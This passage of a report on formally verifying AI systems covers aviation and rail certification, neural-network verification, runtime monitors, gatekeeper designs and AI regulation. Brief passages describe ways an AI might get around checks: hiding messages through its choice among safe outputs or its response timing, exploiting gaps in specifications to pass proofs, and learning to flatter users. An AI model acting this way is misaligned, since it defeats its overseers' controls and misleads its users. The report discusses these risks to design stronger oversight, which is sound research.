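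Formal methods have only a tentative place in this framework. A joint project with Collins Aerospace reported in April 2023 that they could help meet several of the concept paper's objectives, including those on stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The engineers demonstrated them on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance staff on the ground. But EASA says the tools need further development to handle larger models, and the project recommended no particular method. Two years later, Bezzecchi and colleagues described formal methods as still "being explored" as a means of compliance. EASA's September 2026 paper mentions verification and robustness testing but not formal methods. It therefore seems that a developer who wants credit for a proof about a network would have to negotiate it, much as Airbus did before DO-333.

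Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not published its responses, and a second proposal, which will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation, was still to come (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A new version of EASA's concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August, adds guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026). It also covers "advanced automation", where the human user may not be present.

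### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how it uses "issue papers", in which the agency and an applicant agree on how one product will show compliance. Collins Aerospace went through this process with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose a DAL D function so that both sides could work out what evidence a network needs without much risk to a flight.

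Collins submitted test results and a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its training process. The FAA approved the resulting method of compliance, which did not account for the network being only one component of a larger piece of software.

The FAA also has doubts about ED-324, which it thinks focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. It has told industry it wants measurements of the model itself, including its expected error, the confidence in that figure, and its sensitivity (how much the output changes when the input changes slightly). Most of these measurements are statistical, but this approach could still favour proof more than EASA's does, because a verification tool can sometimes prove a limit on sensitivity for every input in a range.

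### Machine learning in the railway standard

The published rail standard, EN 50716, rates machine learning "not recommended" at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4, so a supplier who uses it must justify the choice to the independent assessor. Aviation's draft rules allow learned functions up to a certain level.

A supplier could avoid the problem on lines like Line 14, where separate protection software can brake the train if the driving software goes wrong. A learned program could probably take over the driving there. Replacing a driver who watches for people and fallen trees on an open line would be harder, because the neural network would itself be the protection, with no simpler system to check its output.

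### A property of the ACAS Xu networks

The best-studied networks in this field come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers calculated a score for each possible advisory in each situation and stored the scores in a table. Even a version of the table reduced by a factor of about 180 takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has half a gigabyte of memory (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*). Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in far less space.

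There are 45 networks in the standard test set, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 units, according to *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026). The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its direction, its relative heading and the two speeds. Each network gives five scores, and the advisory with the lowest score wins. One advisory is "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed. A safety property for such a network might read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

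```
IF    the intruder is 1,500 to 2,000 feet away
      it is within 3 degrees of straight ahead
      its heading is within 3 degrees of head-on
      both aircraft fly faster than 900 feet per second
THEN  "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score
```

A verification tool looks for a counterexample, in this case an input that satisfies all the conditions but for which "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score. If the tool proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in those ranges.

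The network's multiplications and additions are easy to analyse. The difficulty comes from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes max(0, sum). If the sum is negative, the unit is off and outputs 0. Otherwise it is on and outputs the sum unchanged. Once the tool has fixed each unit as on or off, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and standard methods can find a counterexample or rule one out. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, the same obstacle as in interlockings with 300 true-or-false variables.

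### How a tool avoids most of the cases

A tiny network shows how tools get round this. It has one input *x*, between −1 and 1, and two units:

```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, −x)
y = a + b
```

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that *y* is never more than 1. A tool that tracks only ranges finds that *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 1, so *y* could be as high as 2, and the proof fails.

The tool can then split the first unit into its two cases. If *x* is 0 or more, *a* equals *x* and *b* is 0, so *y* is at most 1. If *x* is negative, *a* is 0 and *b* equals −*x*, so *y* is again at most 1. Together, the two cases prove the property. However, each split can double the work, and a large network may need a great many splits.

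A better approximation can make the split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, the graph of *a* never rises above the line (1 + *x*)/2, and the graph of *b* never rises above the line (1 − *x*)/2. The two lines add up to 1, so *y* cannot exceed 1. The tool has proved the property without considering separate cases, because the approximation accounts for the fact that *a* and *b* cannot both be large.

The leading tools combine the two ideas by calculating such lines through every layer and splitting units only where the result is too loose to settle the question. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, works this way and runs the calculation on graphics processors.

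### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Reluplex, published in 2017, was the first solver of its type designed for deep neural networks. Researchers used it to prove ten properties about early ACAS Xu networks. Christensen and colleagues credit it with showing that verification was feasible for small networks, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with network size.

ACAS Xu has since become an easy test for the best tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that on one group of ACAS Xu problems where the property held, the tools that succeeded took between 1.4 and 76 seconds each.

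The size of network that formal verification can handle depends on the property being checked. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls formal verification intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. The 2026 competition included much larger networks, such as VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, and a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. The tools did not necessarily solve these problems, and the organisers allowed at most six hours of computing for each set.

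Properties of image networks are also much narrower. A typical one, local robustness, requires that the network's answer for a single picture, say of a runway, stay the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. A proof covers a vast number of slightly altered versions of that one picture, but it does not establish that the original answer was right or that the network would recognise the same runway from another angle. The ACAS Xu property is more useful for certification because it covers every encounter of a certain kind, and an aviation engineer can read it and judge whether it should hold.

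Many tools in the competition reason about exact real numbers, but computers round their results, which creates another difficulty for anyone who wants certification credit. Ladner and colleagues had to tighten the competition's rules in 2026 because the old rules allowed one tool to prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. They now run every claimed counterexample on a fixed version of the software, but they acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on rounding. An aircraft maker would have to show that its proof held for the arithmetic of the aircraft's own computer, much as DO-333 requires for compiled code.

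### Correcting every known error

The ten properties do not fully specify collision avoidance, because a network could satisfy all of them and still give bad advice in situations they do not cover. But unlike most learned systems, ACAS Xu also has the original table, which gives the required answer for each situation it lists.

An architecture called a Safety Net exploits this. Developers compare the network with the table and store the correct answer wherever the two disagree. In service, the system checks these corrections first and uses the network only if none applies.

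In the first version, researchers divided a simplified set of encounters into 304,000 boxes. They used a fast abstract interpretation tool to try to prove that the network gave an acceptable answer throughout each box, then ran slower solvers, including Reluplex, on the boxes the tool left undecided. They added any box still without a proof to the list of corrections.

Christensen and colleagues instead checked every point in two open-source tables modelled on early prototypes of ACAS X. Their best networks matched at least 97% of the entries, and they stored corrections for the rest. Even with the corrections included, the horizontal system took up nearly a thousand times less space than its table, and the vertical one more than ten times less. The networks and corrections together give the right answer at every point in the table, but unlike the proofs about boxes, this guarantee does not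 cover values between the points. The full ACAS X tables are also up to ten thousand times larger than the ones compressed here.

The method works only if the right answers are already known. No table lists every possible camera image and whether it contains a runway. Yet engineers need machine learning most for perception, since in collision avoidance the network only saves memory.

### Letting a simple monitor take over

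With runtime assurance, engineers don't have to prove anything about the network. A small monitor continuously checks the situation and hands control to a simple backup if the network is about to cause a hazard. Engineers verify the monitor, the backup and the handover, and assume that the network might command anything the vehicle can physically do.

Suppose a learned controller flies a drone that must stay above a minimum height. The monitor checks once a second, and the backup can reduce the rate of descent by 4 metres per second every second. If the drone is descending at 20 metres per second, it may lose 20 metres before the next check and a further 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres while levelling out. The monitor must switch to the backup when the drone is 70 metres or less above the limit. It needs a larger margin if the controller could increase the rate of descent between checks. Line 14's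 protection software calculates stopping distances in essentially the same way, and the calculation is simple enough to prove correct.

A backup is harder to design for aircraft than for trains. RATP's protection equipment can stop all the trains, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup must be able to fly it competently. A monitor also needs something reliable to measure. It can compare height with a limit, but no simple formula will reveal that a network has misidentified a runway.

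To get approval, a developer would assign the DAL that the hazard requires to the monitor, the switch and the backup, and argue for a lower level for the learned controller. DO-178C allows this kind of argument for ordinary software if the monitor is independent of what it monitors. The developer would have to show that the learned controller cannot block or delay the monitor, that one faulty sensor cannot affect both, and that the aircraft remains safe if the backup takes over often.

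It is less clear how far authorities will accept this for machine learning. EASA's guidance does not allow a lower assurance level just because the learned component is part of a larger system, so an applicant would need to show that the architecture contains the network's failures. If EASA agreed, a network at DAL C or below could contribute to a more critical function without breaching the limit. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository, assessed runtime assurance among other techniques and still recommended new standards and certification processes for AI. Runtime assurance does create a use for proof, but a supplier would prove the monitor correct rather than the network.

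### What the DAL C limit does to demand

For now, the limit mostly keeps machine learning out of critical functions. At DAL C, tests of ordinary software only have to execute every statement, and Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that some learned systems, such as one that reads runway signs, can already fit existing processes at that level. Developers therefore have little reason to pay for a proof. Testing is weakest at levels A and B, where a proof would be most useful. But the draft standard, ED-324, excludes all networks at those levels, so a company that verified a DAL A network would find no objective in it that the proof could satisfy.

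The limit may still encourage some research by manufacturers that want to use a network in a critical function, because EASA intends to revisit its restrictions as assurance techniques improve. But a manufacturer would have to pay for the research before knowing whether the authorities would change the rules, and any change would also benefit its competitors. Airbus's investment in unit proof was safer, because it could drop its own tests as soon as the authority accepted the method for one aircraft.

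Nothing in the committee's plans suggests that the limit will rise soon. The committee has announced that the second issue of ED-324 will cover more kinds of machine learning, starting with reinforcement learning, but it has said nothing about higher levels.

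## What could be proved about a more general AI system

The proofs described so far concern systems with a narrow job, such as stopping a train or recommending a turn. A more general AI system may do work that its developers never listed, so they cannot write its requirements function by function as Airbus does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to obtain safety guarantees for such systems. It argues that testers can always miss a rare or deliberately hidden failure, and that above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate safety with quantitative evidence, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do.

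### A world model, a specification and a verifier

"Guaranteed safe AI" has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, in that model's terms. The verifier checks that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification within the model, and issues a certificate that others can check.

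The world model is the main addition to what Airbus does. A unit proof relates a function's outputs to its inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues want to relate an AI's outputs to outcomes, such as whether anybody gets hurt, so they need a model of how those outputs affect the world.

The certificate may prove an upper limit on the probability of failure, such as 1%, rather than rule out failure altogether. The model can use probabilities where they are known. Otherwise, it can list the possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and the proof must then hold for all of them.

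Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect (0–1) | Cause-and-effect models, learned and tested against scientific ones (2) or fully audited by experts (3) | Models proved consistent with physics (4), or a guarantee for every possible world (5) |
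| Specification (0–7) | None, human judges' impressions, or plain-language rules that an AI interprets (0–2) | Hand-written rules for a few properties (3), or formal rules with learned concepts or AI-drafted parts (4–5) | Comprehensive hand-written rules (6), or everything people might want in any context (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | No guarantee, or increasingly thorough tests (0–5) | Searches that would cover every case if they ran forever (6–7) | A known limit on what remains unchecked (8), a proved limit on the chance of failure (9), or a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

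They consider only verifier levels 8 to 10 strong enough. A formal proof needs only level 9, because people have to trust only the program that checks it, which can be a few hundred lines long. On these scales, Line 14's protection software had roughly a level 3 specification and a level 9 proof. One system can also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

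### A power grid with a gatekeeper

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, now directs a related programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Ammann names electrical grids as a good fit because the science behind them is solid (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). Grids also have alarms and automatic protection, and *Assured autonomy* (2025) recommends fitting AI into those existing safeguards.

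In a toy example, a city will need between 90 and 100 megawatts (MW) over the next five minutes. It has a local power station and can import cheaper power over two identical lines. An AI system proposes how much the local station should generate. A gatekeeper, which is a small verified program between the AI and the controls, accepts or rejects each proposal:

```
WORLD MODEL    demand is between 90 and 100 MW
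               each line can carry 60 MW
               at most one line fails
SPECIFICATION  no line ever carries more than 60 MW
CHECK          100 − local output ≤ 60
```

If the AI proposes 30 MW, the two lines may have to carry 70 MW between them. That is safe while both work, but if one fails, the other has to carry all 70, so the gatekeeper rejects the proposal. If the AI proposes 40 MW, a single line would carry at most 60. Lower demand only reduces the imports, so one check at 100 MW of demand covers the whole range.

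The gatekeeper does the job that the protection software did on Line 14, so nobody has to prove anything about the AI itself, however complicated it is.

A very capable AI might still hide a message in its choice among many safe settings. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. Here the AI would have to prove that 40 MW is the cheapest safe output, so it could only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. A commenter on Ammann's post noted that the AI might also signal through how long it took to answer.

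Real grids are much harder to model. The check above also covers only fixed settings and does not show that the grid will move smoothly from one to the next. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the ARIA programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that it may be intractable to prove directly that a neural network keeps a grid stable.

The thesis suggests instead using a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is lowest when the system is in its target state and falls at every step until the system gets there. Suppose a grid's frequency is 0.2 hertz too high, and each control step multiplies the error by −0.6. The error goes from 0.2 to −0.12 to 0.072, and its square falls from 0.04 to 0.0144 to about 0.005. Proving that the square always shrinks in this proportion shows that the grid will settle, without having to examine every possible future. An AI can search for a suitable function, and a small trusted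 program can check it.

A central gatekeeper also suits large power stations better than household devices. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, part of the ARIA programme, covers devices at the edge of the grid, which are too numerous for central control. According to the project's description, a lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from using AI for this job. *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) trains a separate neural network for each device, and each network then acts on local measurements without communicating. The training incorporates the physics of the grid, but this does not prove that the trained networks will always respect the grid's limits. A central gatekeeper could not check each decision without the communication that this design avoids, so a safety guarantee would require a proof about the networks themselves.

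Even the toy proof fails if its world model is wrong. Demand might jump to 110 MW, a storm might bring down both lines, or the records might overstate what a line can carry. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this risk. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in a million and a step every five minutes, the risk is at most about 0.03% over a day but 10% over a year. Matching aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour would require ε below about 8 × 10⁻¹¹, which testing could not establish, any more than it could for software. The proof therefore moves the problem from the AI to the model, which is easier to inspect, but a probability this small is no easier to measure there.

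Dalrymple and colleagues would add runtime assurance, with a monitor that checks for signs that the model is wrong. For the grid, the backup might be to run the local station at full power, since operators can't simply switch the grid off.

### An assistant for millions of people

An assistant that writes for millions of people, sends their emails and makes payments is a much harder case. Dalrymple and colleagues use an obvious specification, that it never gives harmful advice, to show how difficult specification can become. Whether advice does harm depends on the person who follows it, since a diet that helps one reader may endanger another. Developers could instead require that the assistant never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network.

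People also disagree about borderline cases of "harm". A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may work until developers train an assistant to minimise it. The assistant might then learn to flatter its users.

The world model would have to cover those users and everyone their messages reach. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be highly accurate and understandable. They suggest listing possible behaviours without probabilities and proving that the specification holds for all of them, as the gatekeeper does for demand between 90 and 100 MW. But readers can do almost anything with a text, and a guide to spotting fraudulent emails, for example, also shows fraudsters how to write better ones. The proof fails if the model includes fraudsters, and the guarantee does not cover them if they are left out. A rule strict enough to hold for every reader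 would block many useful answers.

The proof would have to cover either the network or each text it produced. Existing tools can prove that a network's output stays within a numerical limit, but nobody has a formal definition of harmless text. Ammann agrees that the approach is unpromising for chatbots, because language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

The assistant's actions are more manageable. A gatekeeper for payments could work like this:

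```
pay(recipient, amount):
  if the user has approved this recipient and amount
     and spent + amount ≤ limit
  then send the payment
       spent := spent + amount
  else refuse
```

An engineer could prove that *spent* never exceeds the limit, whatever the AI asks for, in the same way as the rule about trains in the B example. The world model is small, though it must include the assumption that the AI has no other way to reach the money. AWS proved a similar property of its isolation engine, which keeps customers apart whatever programs they run. But the payment proof does not show that the recipient is honest, or that the assistant didn't talk the user into approving a bad purchase.

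### Whether the models can be good enough

Ammann's post replies mainly to two critics. Andrew Dickson wrote an essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety. Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop that drafted the 2024 proposal but declined to co-author it, and later gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

Dickson's basic objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. He writes that any guarantee will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance mission to Mars, whose engineers proved that the landing computer's software was free of internal bugs but did not prove anything about the landing itself.

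Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model but replies that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is correct, any proof that relies only on that limit also holds for the real system.

Dickson is right about what a proof covers, but the same limit applied to Line 14, and RATP still found proof worth paying for. The value of a proof depends on whether its model can be cautious enough to be true and still allow useful actions. A model that assumes demand of 90 to 100 MW may do both. Assuming a range of 0 to 500 MW would be safer, but the gatekeeper would then reject almost every action.

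In a comment on the post, Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that people can build useful models of this kind "risible". Neither side offers measurements. Ammann's most concrete example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation, and she notes that its model had no certified limit on error.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that monitoring, which he supports, would be pointless if developers had a guarantee. This objection is weaker, because a guarantee depends on assumptions and a monitor can check whether they still hold. Matra combined proof with a coded processor on Line 14 because a proof about software assumes that the hardware works.

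Dickson argues that nobody will build a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it is safe, because predicting how a virus affects people would mean simulating a whole body in molecular detail. Ammann replies that a cautious check needs much less. A computer could compare every protein that a virus's genes encode with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any pair might let the virus into a cell. The check would also block some useful gene therapies.

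Ammann's reply shows that a full simulation isn't necessary, but it covers only infection, so a sequence that codes for a toxin could pass. She also concedes that the wider defence system she has in mind is too hard for current technology.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, suggests in a comment that the machine make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. It would be far easier to prove that the machine keeps to the list, because the proof needs no biology. The board would have to judge which sequences are safe, and researchers would have to wait for its approval before making anything new.

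Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer to doubts about modelling people and societies. They argue that if an AI can plan well enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But such a model might exist only inside a neural network, in a form that no expert could audit, which would put it at level 1 on their scale.

Dickson objects that a proof needs detailed and complete measurements of the starting conditions. Ammann answers that a model based on ranges can do without them. This answer addresses missing data but not false data. If an attacker changes the meter readings, the grid can leave its safe range without the gatekeeper detecting it, and a monitor will help only if it has an independent measurement. Even without an attacker, RATP found many errors in Line 14's configuration data.

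Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, but her 2026 thesis still lists this problem among the programme's open challenges, so for now Dickson's objection is stronger than her answer.

Dickson expects guarantees to cover short periods at best. Ammann replies that short guarantees are still useful, because the verifier can check the system again before each one ends. Shorter periods make each proof easier, but they do not remove the risk of errors in the model. On the figures above, 365 daily guarantees carry the same total risk of 10% as a single year-long guarantee, unless somebody notices and corrects errors in the model during the year.

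### Whether the method reaches the systems that matter

Hatfield-Dodds says that the weights of large models are "completely intractable to reason about". Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the proposal does not depend on proofs about the weights, because the verifier checks outputs against a world model. That is a good answer for the grid, but it leaves the problem of specifying what text is acceptable from the assistant.

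His more serious complaint is that people argue the proposal is feasible by pointing to closed, well-understood domains, but argue it is important by pointing to the dangers of general AI. The complaint fits the 2024 paper, whose examples range from translating computer code to medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate.

Ammann's version is narrower. She hopes that many separate applications, especially in critical infrastructure, would make society harder to attack, and she does not claim to solve all AI risk. The aim is coherent, but it would leave general assistants largely unverified.

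Omohundro also reports in his comment an argument from the talk that AI restricted to such tool-like work would be unstable and uncompetitive. He replies that an AI that only accepts formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved. The assistant is a counterexample, because its users seldom have a formal problem to give it.

Hatfield-Dodds also called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought it unfair to say this less than a year after the paper appeared, and pointed to projects that ARIA was funding, which have since changed direction.

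### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million. The aim in its first thesis, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. A further hope was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verifiable gatekeepers.

In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why ARIA had cancelled a planned £18 million machine-learning effort. AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities he had intended to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing, storing and checking models and proofs.

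ARIA then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the original plan assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and progress had proved this wrong. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in the thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. These reasons support Hatfield-Dodds's doubts about whether restricted AI could compete, but they do not show that gatekeepers fail technically.

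ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals published in May, asks teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, building and verifying for six weeks before an independent "red team" spends a week trying to break the result. ARIA has funded eight such projects, including ones to contain AI agents and to protect code on Android devices. It was still accepting *Safeguarded AI* proposals in early December 2026.

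ARIA's programme ends in late 2027. Its first group of projects on physical systems will run to completion, including one that has interviewed more than 80 professionals about pharmaceutical supply chains. The thesis still lists energy and transport as later possibilities, but ARIA is now mostly using AI to prove things about software and has put off showing that an AI can safely run a system such as a power grid.

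### What AI has done to the cost of proof

Proving ordinary software correct has taken an enormous amount of work. ARIA's call puts the verification of seL4, the core of a secure operating system, at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At 1,700 working hours a year, that is about five hours a line, compared with 13 for SACEM. CompCert, the proved compiler that Airbus uses, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

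AI is well suited to writing proofs because a checking program rejects any that are wrong. An aircraft maker could therefore argue that, under DO-330, it needs to qualify the checker but not the AI.

The best available measurements are success rates. In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, Bursuc and colleagues gave general-purpose AI models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for a program that met each one, with a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for Rust), and 27% in Lean. Ammann had earlier reported that the success rate on miniF2F, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 26% to 63% in a year. Current models are considerably stronger than those tested.

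ARIA gives no figure for what a finished, AI-proved product costs compared with one that people proved or tested, but its budgets give some idea of what it expects. A typical team has two to four people and may spend up to £200,000 on computing per cycle. Over 10 to 15 months, computing could take up to £1.1 million to £1.6 million out of a total of £2.5 million to £3.5 million. AI therefore replaces some scarce labour with a large computing bill, at least on ambitious projects.

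Judging by Siemens's figures for the Canarsie line in New York, the project would have saved only about a third of its effort if AI had done all the refinement and manual proof without any human effort. Most of the rest went into formalising the requirements.

### Why people still have to get the specification right

Bursuc and colleagues supplied the specifications, so their results do not show whether AI can write the right ones. Specifications can be wrong even for simple programs. For example, a developer might ask for a function that sorts a list and specify only that the output must be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove that it does. If the developer adds that the output must be as long as the input, a function that replaces every item with zero will pass. The specification must also require the output to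 contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

Dalrymple expects proofs to be harder than tests for AI systems to cheat, because a proved program has to be correct in every case. But the proof covers only the properties in the specification. An AI that looks for the easiest program to prove may find gaps in the specification that a human programmer would never think of exploiting.

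AI can help people find these gaps by proposing rules, looking for contradictions and generating surprising examples. Dickson thought that AI would help much more with proving than with modelling and specification, while Ammann expected it to help with both. The benchmark results support their shared view that AI would help with proving. Ammann's forecast about specification is plausible but still lacks comparable evidence. In her thesis, she treats specification as unfinished work and says that as proof expands, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then audit.

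ARIA has a red team partly because even when a program has been proved correct, its specification may be incomplete or the list of attacks considered may leave some out. According to the call, only an estimated 30–40% of losses from cyberattacks come from purely technical attacks. Most of the rest involve methods such as deceiving people or compromising suppliers, which even a perfect proof about the software would not stop.

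Using AI to write proofs could also remove a useful check on specifications. On SHOLIS, the people writing proofs caught faults that reviewers of the specification had missed. If an AI writes the proofs, nobody has to read the specification that closely unless the developer pays somebody to.

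## Whether a mandate could make verified AI competitive

AI may make proofs cheaper, but a developer who pays for one gains little if customers and authorities will accept weaker evidence. The main AI laws and proposals in the United States and Europe rely on disclosure, tests and audits. None appears to require a proof, or to excuse a developer who provides one from other work.

### What current rules demand

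Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. California and New York require developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and to report on their models' capabilities and risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. California's law is in force and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the news site The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has similar rules and will also require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer could describe a proof in its framework, but would still have to meet all the other requirements.

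*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares states' attempts to regulate AI. The strictest bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. If that pattern holds, AI developers would have to be using formal proof widely before a state required it, much as French railways were using the B method before EN 50128 rated formal methods.

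The EU AI Act leaves more room for proof. Suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, must show that the systems conform to the Act before selling them. Natan Levy and Gadi Perl point out in *Bounding the Black Box* that the articles on risk management and on accuracy and robustness require documentation but don't specify what form the evidence must take. A supplier could therefore submit a proof. But the Act sets no acceptable failure rate, so a rival with much weaker evidence might also satisfy it.

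President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to measure models' cyber abilities with classified tests, and to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not mention proof. Under one clause, nothing in the same section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits what officials can do under the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law.

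Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that a White House economic official pushed for the clause. The investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, secured the 30-day limit and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory.

A developer could not easily use a proof to satisfy this scheme, because the tests measure what a model can do, while a safety proof is about what a system will never do. The criteria are also secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In practice, the government may be less restrained than the order suggests. ARI (2026), an advocacy group's plan for federal rules, claims that the administration is "regularly preventing" releases on criteria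 it has not specified.

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that they agreed to set up internal controls and a team to check them, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of the board provide oversight. The companies have until 31 December to hire the auditors and until 31 January to adopt minimum standards for their controls. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor might be impressed by a proof that a control works, but the companies set the standards, and none of them has to choose a control that can be proved to work.

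### Proposals for compulsory testing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the United States to regulate frontier AI much as the FAA regulates aircraft. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes that a qualified third party test each model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk. The testers could work for a public agency or for private firms that the government authorises and inspects.

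The plan copies the FAA's power to refuse approval, but not its practice of checking software against traceable requirements. Amodei's essay mentions neither such requirements nor proof.

OpenAI's plan, also from June, is weaker. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, explains that under the plan, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. But CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

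The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published a draft law, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, on 4 December 2026. The act's summary calls for independent safety testing before companies use or deploy dangerous systems, and for a ban on the most dangerous, but does not mention proof. The ban would create demand for proof only if a developer could avoid it by proving a system safe.

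| Rule or proposal | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Binding, New York's from January 2027 | Published frameworks and reports |
| Illinois law | Binding, with audits from 2028 | Similar disclosure and a yearly audit |
| EU AI Act | Binding, in stages | Conformity assessment, form of evidence open |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary for developers | Classified tests of cyber ability |
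| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and an outside auditor |
| Amodei's plan | Proposed | Third-party tests for four risks |
| OpenAI's plan | Proposed | CAISI tests and yearly audits |
| Future of Life Institute's draft | Proposed | Independent tests before use or deployment |

Bills in Congress follow the same pattern. A House draft, summarised by Rep. Trahan's office in *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which sounds like a safety target. It also provides for "independent verification organizations", but LawAI, a legal research group, describes these as third-party companies that would audit developers, so "verification" here does not mean formal verification. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make deployment conditional on an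 Energy Department evaluation programme and fine violators daily, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators from both parties had also discussed a legal duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. A Republican objection then blocked a safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

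### Affirmative safety

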